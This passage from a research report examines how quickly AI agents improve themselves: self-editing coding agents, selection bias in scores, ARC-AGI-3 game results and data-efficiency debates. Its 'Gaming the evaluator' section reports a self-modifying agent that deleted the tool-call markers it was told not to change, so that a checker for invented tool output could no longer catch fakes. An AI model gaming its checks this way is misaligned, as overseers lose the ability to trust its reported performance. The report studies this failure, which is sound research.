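| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 120 | 81.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60 | 68.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89 | 65.2% | 73.0% | 71.9% |

The average gain across the twelve results is 4.5 points, and the largest is 11.2 points, on Terminal-Bench. Many of the differences amount to only a few tasks. For example, the adaptive DeepSeek agent's 5.0-point gain on SWE-bench Multilingual is three tasks out of 60. However, the average score of the two final agents was higher than the original's in all six rows, and Yang and colleagues did not pick these agents by their scores.

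The adaptive DeepSeek agent's lower cost may matter more than its extra successes. On the 39 multilingual tasks that both it and the original agent solved, the adaptive agent cost 38.5% less to run. Over all 60 tasks, the average cost per task fell from 5.2 to 3.3 cents. The search cost $4.03, so the savings would cover it after a little over 200 similar tasks.

SelfSearch still uses interaction data, because editing code is a task with steps and results. Each search consisted of 22 editing sessions, the first two of which only supplied records. For comparison, Yang and colleagues ran two searches that tested each of ten versions on ten tasks. With DeepSeek, these searches cost about twice as much as SelfSearch and produced agents that were no better overall.

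### Picking a lucky version

Even in a search where no change makes any difference, one version will come out on top. Suppose 80 versions of an agent all succeed exactly half the time, and each attempts 60 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60), or about 6.5 points. The best of K such scores lies on average κ standard errors above the true rate. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give κ as about 1.03 for 4 versions and 1.77 for 16, and for 80 it is about 2.43. The winner's average score is then

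50% + 2.43 × 6.5 points ≈ 66%

The developers would report a 16-point improvement in an agent that hadn't improved at all. More tests help, but slowly:

| Equally good versions | Apparent gain with 60 tests each | With 200 tests each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 points | 4 points |
| 16 | 11 points | 6 points |
| 80 | 16 points | 9 points |

With 80 versions, the right-hand column would take 16,000 attempts. The calculation somewhat exaggerates the effect because it treats the scores as independent. Real versions share much of their code and attempt the same tasks, so their scores tend to rise and fall together.

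The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot result looks like an example of this. The winning version scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to compare versions, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14% on both, so the gap isn't explained by the 50 tasks being easier.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) measured how much luck had inflated the scores of accepted versions by retesting them. Three versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the system accepted them, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 on the retest. A lucky score also gives the next version a higher score to beat, so the system may reject a harmless change or even a good one.

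Hu and Tang ran GEPA with only 16 validation questions and checked the results on 600 others. On one set of questions, GEPA's score rose by 38.8 points on the validation questions but by 19.2 on the others. On another set, the gains were 18.8 and 1.2 points. With 256 validation questions, the two gains differed by at most 3 points.

GEPA's real gains were about as large with 16 validation questions as with 256. The smaller set let GEPA try many more prompts in the same total number of attempts, which seems to have made up for choosing among them less reliably. Noisy testing may therefore distort the reported progress more than it harms the agent. A separate check at the end needs few questions. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

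### Fitting the test tasks

Retesting on the same tasks catches luck, but it doesn't catch changes that help only with those tasks. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, ran the Darwin Gödel Machine again with a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. It used 810 test attempts and cost about $45. They compared it with their own system, ELITE, which makes several changed versions in each round and merges the compatible changes into one agent, without looking at any task scores. These are averages over three runs:

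| Success rate | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine chose its versions by their scores on the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks. It gained 26.7 points there but nothing on SWE-bench Verified or Polyglot. ELITE started from the same agent and improved on both of those, so generally useful changes were possible. With another model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified but still nothing on Polyglot.

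If developers care only about the tasks at hand, trying again may work better than rewriting the harness. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, gave several methods the same budget of five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The original harness succeeded 67.6% of the time. An evolved harness reached 69.7%, and five independent attempts with the original harness reached 82.0% when a test could pick out a successful one. Without tests, the model had to choose among its own attempts, and the gap narrowed to 72.3% for independent attempts against 67.4% for the evolved harness. Rewriting the harness could still be worthwhile if it helped with later tasks, but the study found little benefit on tasks kept out of the search, except in long games.

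### Gaming the evaluator

An agent that rewrites its own code may also find a change that raises the score without doing the job. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they applied the Darwin Gödel Machine to a different problem, which was that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run a tool when it hadn't, and invented the output. The harness marked real tool calls with special text, and a checker flagged a fake if that text appeared in the model's own writing.

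One of 150 versions reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, although the agent had been told not to change them. The checker then had nothing to find, and the model could still invent tool calls. The best version that didn't cheat scored 1.67.

The agent couldn't see the checker's code in this experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that the agent gamed the checker more often when it could see the code. Searching through many versions makes gaming harder to avoid, because if even one version games the checker, the search will rank it above the versions that don't.

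### Do later rounds improve faster?

A coding agent that gets better at programming should also get better at editing itself. For self-improvement to accelerate, this effect would have to be strong enough that each round brings a larger gain than the last, or the same gain in fewer attempts.

The best evidence that it matters which agent makes the edits comes from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the original agent made all of them. It reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 50.0% for the full system, and its gains tapered off early. But the full system's run cost $22,000, compared with $10,000, because more of its versions worked and went on to further tests. Some of its advantage may come from the extra testing. In SelfSearch, having the original agent do all the editing lowered the average success rate by 1.7 points with GPT and 2.9 with DeepSeek, and both differences could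 be due to chance.

Neither experiment shows gains growing from round to round, and in several others the gains shrank. In one ELITE run, the first accepted change raised the success rate from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four together added 5.0 points. In log-odds, the first change added 1.09 and the other four together added 0.38, so the slowdown isn't just an effect of approaching 100%. When Hu and Tang had a small model rewrite its own one-sentence instruction, the first generation produced 90% to 112% of the final gain, so in some cases the later rewrites lowered performance.

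Part of the reason is probably that these agents start with obvious gaps. SelfSearch began with an agent much like the original Darwin Gödel Machine, which could only overwrite whole files. In the GPT run, both lines added exact text replacement and viewing by line number within three generations. The final GPT agents used text replacement on more than three quarters of the benchmark tasks. Much of the work in the last five generations went into a tool for reading records of editing sessions, but neither agent used it on any benchmark task. The tool may have made the agents better at improving themselves, but Yang and colleagues didn't measure whether it helped later sessions achieve more.

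An agent that starts with a better harness may improve more evenly. Ren and colleagues also ran ELITE on an established coding agent with Claude Opus 5.5. On 60 tasks, the first accepted change gained one task, the next two gained four, and the last three gained two. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), extending the time for improvement from 24 to 48 hours raised one model's score at a steady rate, while another's rose quickly and then levelled off.

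*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that diminishing returns are inevitable as long as the set of changes an agent can make stays fixed. An agent can avoid them only if its new tools keep making further useful changes possible. Even then, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that a larger gain in one round need not make the next round shorter, and that testing may require more resources. A more direct test would be to give the first and tenth versions of an agent the same program to improve and the same number of test attempts, then compare how much each version improves it.

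## Learning unfamiliar games: agents compared with people on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games with no stated rules or goal. Agents therefore start with much less information than when they book tables or fix programs, where they only have to learn the details of something familiar. The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time.

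### The games

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes the format. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, and then sees the new grid. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. A language model receives the grid as text, with a short prompt telling it to win.

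The designers left out numbers, letters, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to avoid similarities to existing games. In the game cd82, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover both effects and then work out that the aim is to copy the pattern shown in the top left corner.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player learned earlier. Apart from some introductory levels, ARC Prize accepted a level only if random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 tries. An agent that learned only from winning would therefore have almost nothing to learn from. Each grid provides far more information, up to 16,384 bits (4,096 cells at four bits each), though most of it usually repeats the previous grid.

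ARC Prize has published 25 of the games as examples. It uses 55 others to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its own competition. These 110 games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different.

### Relative Human Action Efficiency

ARC Prize calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. Suppose a person needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a. The agent's score for the level is

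S = min( 1.15, (h / a)² )

or 0 if it doesn't finish. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. For a game of n levels, of which the agent finishes the first k, it is

E = min( (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n) )

The overall score is the average over all games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason, calculate or run its own programs for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

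Because the score squares the ratio of human actions to agent actions, an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level. ARC Prize stops an agent once it has taken five times as many, so a finished level earns at least 4%.

Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 | 1 |
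| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0 | 5 |

On level 1, the squared ratio is 1.56, but the cap reduces it to 1.15. The game score is

(1 × 1.15 + 2 × 1.00 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.64 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 43.1%

The first term in the formula for E caps the score of an agent that finishes only four of the five levels at 10/15, or 66.7%. Without that cap, an agent that played all four very efficiently would score 76.7%.

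The technical report prints the level formula slightly differently, with the cap inside the square. That version would allow a level score of up to 132% and change the example to 44.2%. It is probably a misprint, because the report's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give the maximum as 115%.

An agent can score 100% without matching people on every level. If the agent in the example earned 1.15 on each of the first four levels, it could take 59 actions on the last one, where the baseline is 50, and still get 100% for the game.

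### Where the human baseline comes from

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games, with ten people per game. Each person had one attempt at a game and received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game solved. To set the baseline for each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by number of actions and takes the one in the middle. If the number of finishers is even, it takes whichever of the middle two used more actions, so the baseline is the third-best player whether four or five people finished.

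In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described the baseline as the median among players who finished the level, from tests of about 500 people. This is a less exact description of the same baseline. An ordinary median would average the middle two players' results when the number of players is even, but this makes little difference.

The baseline was stricter until April, when ARC Prize changed it from the second-best player to the median player, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize made the switch because, on at least one level, matching the second-best player could depend on a lucky early choice. At the same time, it raised the cap on a level from 100% to 115%. Together, the changes added only about half a point to scores. That account gives 458 participants instead of 486, perhaps because ARC Prize excluded people who had skipped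 through the games with little effort.

The baseline is higher than an average person's performance. ARC Prize calls the games 100% solvable by humans, which means that at least two people finished each one. On the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All 10 players finished the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Anyone who gives up on level 4 doesn't affect the baseline for level 5, so the more able players set the baseline for the hardest levels, which also count most. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

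### Scores from March to December

When the benchmark launched, the best of the four leading models that ARC Prize tested scored 0.50%. Nine months later, a model scored 100%:

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
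| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The Opus 5 figure comes from The Decoder. The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the results that ARC Prize released on December 4.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for about two months.

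Smaller teams have made progress too. In August 2025, the research group Tufa Labs won a preview competition with a score of 12.58%, using a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture. It also won the 2026 competition, scoring 72.56% with an open-source system that runs offline. The two competitions used different games, so the rise in score is only a rough measure of progress.

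### Fewer actions than people

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and an average of 51.7% fewer per level. It ran at the highest reasoning setting, with its reasoning preserved between moves. This result contradicted ARC Prize's expectation before the launch that people would continue to need fewer actions than AI, because even an agent that eventually solved a game might have to explore far more than a person would.

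ARC Prize still finds that systems relying on brute force need many more actions than people. For the leading models, it describes an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model plays about as efficiently as people once it understands how a game works.

These totals include both actions that teach the player how the game works and actions that carry out a plan. Suppose the shortest solution to a level takes 15 moves, a person takes 40 and the agent takes 19. The person used 25 extra moves and the agent 4. The person made some of those 25 to find out what the keys do, but others may have been careless moves made after they already understood the game. The result shows that Astra used fewer extra moves overall, but not how many fewer experiments it needed to learn the rules.

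People also had little reason to save moves. They earned $5 for each game they solved, regardless of how many moves they used, and a move takes a person about a second. Trying a key is often easier than thinking about what it might do. Some participants did restart levels to find a shorter solution, but paying people to use fewer moves would probably have lowered the baseline. Astra didn't know how ARC Prize would score it either, but it could reason at length before every move. It also received exact coordinates as text, while people had to judge positions by eye.

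Even allowing for these advantages, the result suggests that language models can learn something new without more experience than people need. Agents that learned only from rewards needed hundreds of attempts at a single text game or software task. Astra had one run at each game and usually finished in fewer moves than a person.

### Writing down the rules

The failures of the spring models help explain what changed. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded games for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and found that the models usually noticed what their actions did but failed to turn those observations into rules. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key dip the container in paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the pattern.

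The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about matching keys, as the arcade game Breakout and wasted moves testing ideas that made sense only in Breakout.

Completing a level could even make a wrong idea harder to correct. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions by acting on the wrong idea that a click teleported its character, which happened to work there. The second level required pushing shapes into place, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. It scored 2.04% for the game, because the first of seven levels counts for only 1/28 of the total.

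Astra wrote down more precise rules. In one game, it recorded the lengths of several coloured mechanisms, the coordinates of the controls that changed them and the sequence of changes it planned to make, using a compact notation it invented as it played. Other models had done something similar, but ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually exact and dense.

In a harness named PRO-LONG, Astra could also run code, and it turned its rules into programs. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat, one to predict where patrols would move, and one to compare its predictions with what happened. Participants in the human tests had no such tools, so this run measures the model and its software together.

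A written rule saves actions in two ways. Once an agent has recorded 40 moves, it can test a new rule on all 40 without making another move. For example, if it suspects that a red block stops movement, it can look for a recorded move in which the character passed through one. It can also try out plans inside its model of the game and carry out only the best. Web agents that use online search have to click through real pages to compare plans, whereas an agent with a model of the game needs only computation.

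Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built Schema, the harness described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model decide what the objects in the grid are and which of their properties matter. The model then writes a program that predicts how each action changes the objects, tests it against the recorded moves, and uses it to plan. If a move has an unexpected result, the model revises the program.

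GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, versus 13.33% under the standard harness. A version of Schema that used Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 98.98%. Some of the gain came from second tries. If a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it with a stronger model or reasoning setting and kept the better result. The score excludes moves from the discarded run, although they are also interaction data.

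OPINE-World, an entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, has one agent play while another rewrites a program that imitates the game and looks for cases where the program is wrong. OPINE-World scored 78.4% on the public games for $1,040, or about $42 per game.

Scores on public games can reflect knowledge that the developers put into the harness. In the technical report, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game with a harness from Duke University, but it scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. The Duke researchers had developed the harness on only three games. Astra's 99.9% is stronger evidence because it comes from private games and a harness with no strategies for playing them.

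### Keeping the record

OpenAI looked into Sol's low score in July and found that the harness was discarding much of what the model had learned. After each move, it deleted the model's private reasoning. Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid takes 4,096 characters, so at most 42 grids would fit, while a game can produce several hundred.

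OpenAI changed both settings. Sol kept its reasoning, and when the conversation grew too long, it summarised the earlier part instead of losing it (OpenAI calls this compaction). Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past level 1 on the official leaderboard. OpenAI doesn't give separate scores for the two settings, so we can't tell which mattered more.

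François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed the benchmark, accepted the change. The Decoder reported that he considers such settings fair if they weren't made for ARC-AGI-3, every customer can use them, and the tester reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes two scores, one from its standard harness and one from a "provider adapter". The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapter uses the developer's own method for preserving reasoning and summarising.

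The second kind of harness made more difference to Astra than the amount of reasoning did:

| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
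| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Constantin notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. In the games Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster.

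With the standard harness, Astra unexpectedly scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but a model with its private reasoning turned off may do more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. If so, the result is further evidence that performance depends heavily on what the model can still read on its next turn.

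An agent can keep its full history without putting all of it in the context. PRO-LONG stores the history in a separate log and has the model retrieve the parts it needs. According to Strands Agents, whose kit for building agents uses the same approach, PRO-LONG used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and another specialised harness with similar scores. Across the 25 public games, an agent built with the kit wrote 734 short programs, or about 29 per game. The approach fits the earlier finding that puzzle-solving agents did better with their raw records than with notes they kept rewriting.

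### Sensi: learning the wrong rules quickly

An agent can also record rules that are clear and consistent but false. *Sensi* (Arjmandi, 2026) gave an agent three things to learn in order: what each action does, how actions affect the player's energy, and how to win. A language model compared pictures of successive grids and listed the changes. A second model wrote rules, a third chose actions to test them, and a fourth scored the agent's understanding from 1 to 10. Once the score reached 8, the agent treated the rules as established facts and moved on to the next topic.

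Sensi finished this programme in about 32 actions without solving any levels. The model that compared the pictures had made mistakes, and the rules based on those mistakes were consistent with one another but wrong. The marker received the rules and a set of criteria but not the grids, so it could judge whether the rules sounded complete but couldn't check whether they were true. Mistakes about the first topic were then treated as facts when Sensi moved on to the second.

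An earlier version without the programme or the marker had done better. It learned 15 correct facts about ls20 and solved the first two levels. On the third, it stopped revising its ideas and repeated single actions for more than 100 turns.

Arjmandi compares Sensi's 32 actions with the 1,600 to 3,000 that another system reportedly needs to build a working model of one game, and describes Sensi as 50 to 94 times as data-efficient. The comparison is misleading because Sensi took 32 actions to satisfy the marker, and nobody knows how many this version would need to learn the game.

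Schema's design guards against this kind of failure because its rules have to predict the recorded moves. If Sensi had checked its rules about what each key does against the grids, some of the false ones would probably have failed immediately.

### How far the games resemble other tasks

Checking rules against the record works unusually well in these games because the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one contradiction is enough to reject a rule. On a booking site, by contrast, a correct click can time out, or someone else can book the last table while the agent is choosing a time. If a correct rule works only nine times out of ten, one failure is weak evidence against it, and the agent needs repeated trials to distinguish it from a wrong rule.

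The games are also small. A player has at most six keys and a click, can see the whole grid, and knows when a level is over. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, will test whether systems can come up with new ideas, and Faisal reports that it should launch in early 2027.

It is also uncertain how unfamiliar the games were to Astra. ARC Prize tried to make each one new and kept the test games private, but a developer could still generate large numbers of games in the same format and train a model on them. The technical report describes a test on an earlier ARC benchmark in which Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour names for numbered cells without being told which number stood for which colour. This suggests that its training data included many such puzzles. A model that has practised on similar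 games may know which experiments to try first, and the action count doesn't include that practice.

Astra also used a lot of computation per action. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the agent cost about 27 times as much, though it needed fewer moves.

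## What early gains imply for the pace of improvement

Agent Q's success rate at booking tables rose by 63 points in a day. Someone could take this as evidence for three separate claims: that the agent will soon book tables almost perfectly, that agents will learn other jobs just as quickly, or that each improvement will make the next one come sooner. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

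### Three claims and what each would take

A large early gain can lead to either rapid mastery or an early plateau. Agent Q failed on 81.4% of bookings before practice and 18.3% after one day. If each further day cut failures by the same factor, it would fail on 4.1% after a second day and 0.9% after a third. But the same two results also fit a curve on which failures level off at 15%. Distinguishing between these curves would require testing the agent on new bookings at more points during its practice. The success rate an agent needs also depends on how it is used. An agent that succeeds on 95% of bookings has only a 60% chance of completing ten without a failure.

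Researchers can show that other tasks will need equally few attempts only if they choose a set of tasks in advance and count the attempts on all of them, including those where the agent never improved. Otherwise the published figure covers only the tasks where the method worked. The total number of attempts also depends on whether learning carries over between tasks. If every website takes 3,200 attempts, a thousand websites take 3.2 million, but an agent that carries over what it learns should need fewer attempts for its hundredth website than for its tenth. Gou and colleagues measured a gain on new software tasks that was less than a tenth of the gain on practised ones, so some learning carried over, but not much.

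The claim that each round of improvement speeds up the next is about the time between gains of equal size. Suppose the first such gain takes 10 months. If each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, they take 10, 8, 6.4 months and so on, and the total approaches

10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 months

however many gains there are. (Something would of course stop the series before it got to infinity.) If each takes 100% as long, progress continues at a steady pace, and at 120% it slows down. All three cases start with the same 10 months, so a fast first round is compatible with any of them. Gains that merely add up, as they did over five training cycles in text games, are also compatible with all three. Agents that rewrote their own code mostly gained less in later rounds.

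### From attempts to calendar time

The number of attempts determines how long learning takes only in combination with the length of an attempt and the number of copies of the agent that can practise at once. For N attempts of length d across K copies, the time is about

T = (N / K) × d

| | One copy | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 five-minute attempts | 250 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 3,000 week-long experiments | over 57 years | 30 weeks |

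A tenfold improvement in data efficiency would save a little over two hours in the top right-hand cell (websites) and 27 weeks in the cell below it (laboratory experiments). A developer can therefore often make up for poor data efficiency on websites by renting more computers, but doing the same for laboratory experiments would require building more laboratories.

The formula assumes that no attempt has to wait for another. In practice, an agent makes a batch of attempts, learns from them and then makes the next batch, so the time can't be shorter than the number of rounds multiplied by d. If the 3,000 attempts come in 50 rounds of 60, the five-minute attempts take just over four hours and the week-long experiments take 50 weeks. Running more than 60 copies wouldn't shorten these times.

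This makes the advantage of learning from notes smaller in calendar time than in attempts. Suppose an agent with notes needs 20 week-long experiments, each planned after reading the result of the last, so it takes 20 weeks. Reinforcement learning with the 50 rounds above needs 3,000 experiments, 150 times as many, but takes only 50 weeks, 2.5 times as long, if 60 laboratories work in parallel. With a single laboratory, it takes 57 years.

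In AI research, an agent can test a bug fix in minutes, while a new way of pretraining a large model may take weeks to try. Fast gains on work that is quick to test therefore don't show how fast gains will come on work that is slow to test.

### A million-fold gap to human learning?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, argues that models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and that it isn't clear they have become much better at learning from each example. On this view, reinforcement learning is largely a way of producing data: the model makes many attempts, a checker picks out the good ones, and the model trains on those. Developers also pay at least hundreds of experts per skill to provide demonstrations. Patel mentions job advertisements for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files.

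If data matters more than training tricks, a fast gain on one task mostly reflects data collected for that task, and the next task will need its own. Patel's evidence is that the best open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. A competitor can copy data by querying a public model but can't copy its training tricks that way, so the short lag suggests that data matters more. This evidence is indirect, since training tricks can also spread when researchers publish their methods or change employers.

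The comparison with people starts from an estimate that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day and 18 years, this comes to

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

which Patel rounds to 200 million tokens. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. At 10 trillion tokens, the ratio is 50,000. For the 33 trillion tokens of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model it is 165,000, and it takes 200 trillion to reach a million. The million-fold gap that people quote from the essay is therefore the top of the range.

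#### What counts as data

The gap is much smaller if the count includes what a person sees, hears and touches. Patel estimates this total at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would make DeepSeek's training data roughly 100 to 3,000 times as large. Counting in bits can even reverse the gap. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that a person's eyes send the brain very roughly 12 million bits of distinct information per second. Over the 200 million seconds that a child is awake before age 12, this adds up to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text at four bits each.

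Patel replies that people who are born blind or deaf are just as intelligent, although they miss much of this stream. Deaf people who communicate by signing and reading may take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is a good reason to put little weight on the count in bits, which is mostly vision. The senses may still teach people something useful, because a blind child learns about objects by handling them.

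Evolution is another possible source of human knowledge. Patel argues that the genome is too small to hold a pretrained brain. Its roughly 3 billion letters take up less than a gigabyte at two bits each, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. But a small genome could specify a good learning procedure and some useful expectations about the world, and prior knowledge makes a big difference when people start a task. In a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, people finished a simple platform game in under two minutes, but took more than 20 minutes when the researchers disguised objects such as ladders, keys and monsters so that they were unrecognizable.

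How much more experience self-driving cars need than people depends heavily on what is counted. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. Even after adding 16 years of experience of the physical world, Patel finds that self-driving cars have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. Those 16 years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its system switched on, which at 30 miles an hour takes about 3,600 times as long. At the same speed, Waymo's 200 million driverless miles take only about 70 times as long, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Part of the difference from people may come from the car's computer. In one Tesla model it has 16 gigabytes of memory, which limits the size of the network, and smaller networks generally need more data.

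#### How far larger models could close it

Could larger models simply learn as efficiently as people? The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters. The Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, gives a model's error at predicting text as

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When a developer divides a fixed amount of computing between N and D in the best way, the term for parameters is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the term for data. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term at all, so its data term could grow to 1.82 times its old size without raising the error. The data could then shrink by a factor of

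1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel gives about 10. Either way, size alone comes nowhere near closing a gap of thousands or more.

The calculation is sound, but it is about predicting the next token, which people are bad at. A person would probably never reach the error rate used to compare the models. The calculation also doesn't cover how many attempts a larger model needs to learn a new task after pretraining, and a modest improvement in prediction could make a large difference to that number.

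#### Learning in context, and sharing the cost

It may be fairest to compare pretraining with evolution and childhood, and in-context learning with an adult's practice. A frontier model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people did in unfamiliar games. On this comparison, models may already learn as efficiently from data as people do.

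Patel's best answer is that developers still need large amounts of data to train one more skill into a pretrained model that has already read most of the internet, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. Patel also says that the model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each practice problem, while a student might do it once or twice. That is true of some training runs, but the web agent that Yang and colleagues trained on live sites made only about 25 attempts per task.

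These positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about learning in the context and the other is about learning in the weights. The gap reappears whenever a lesson has to last beyond the context and notes aren't enough. Methods such as Experience Distillation have begun to narrow it, at least on tasks the agent has practised.

A large gap may also matter little commercially, as Patel accepts. Developers train a model once and copy it, so every copy benefits from the same practice. Yang and colleagues' agent made 54,000 attempts, which would take a person 4,500 hours, or more than two working years, at five minutes each. If copies of the agent go on to carry out 54 million tasks, that is one practice attempt per thousand tasks.

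The sharing works for common tasks, but it doesn't help with an accounting system that one company uses 200 times a year. How quickly agents take over work therefore depends partly on how much of that work is unfamiliar. Patel thinks that even software engineers face problems far from the training data every day, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

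### Could AI researchers solve the data problem?

Even if AI needs a lot of data to learn, a company could use it to look for a learning method that needs less. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, bases its argument in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) on this possibility. The essay is about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems inside a data centre improve AI software faster and faster, with little growth in computing power.

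In the first of the argument's three stages, AI catches up with human researchers, so that a company would make about as much progress with only its AIs as with only its people. Forethought thinks a shortage of data could delay this considerably, because AIs have plenty of code to learn from but few records of how good researchers choose experiments.

The second stage is the explosion itself, which Forethought argues wouldn't need ever more data, since progress in software means getting the same ability from less data and computing, and researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments. The explosion could still need better data. Developers now get that from human experts, but once AI is better than the experts, it has to generate its own examples above their level. It could do this by thinking for longer, or by setting itself problems that are hard to solve and easy to check.

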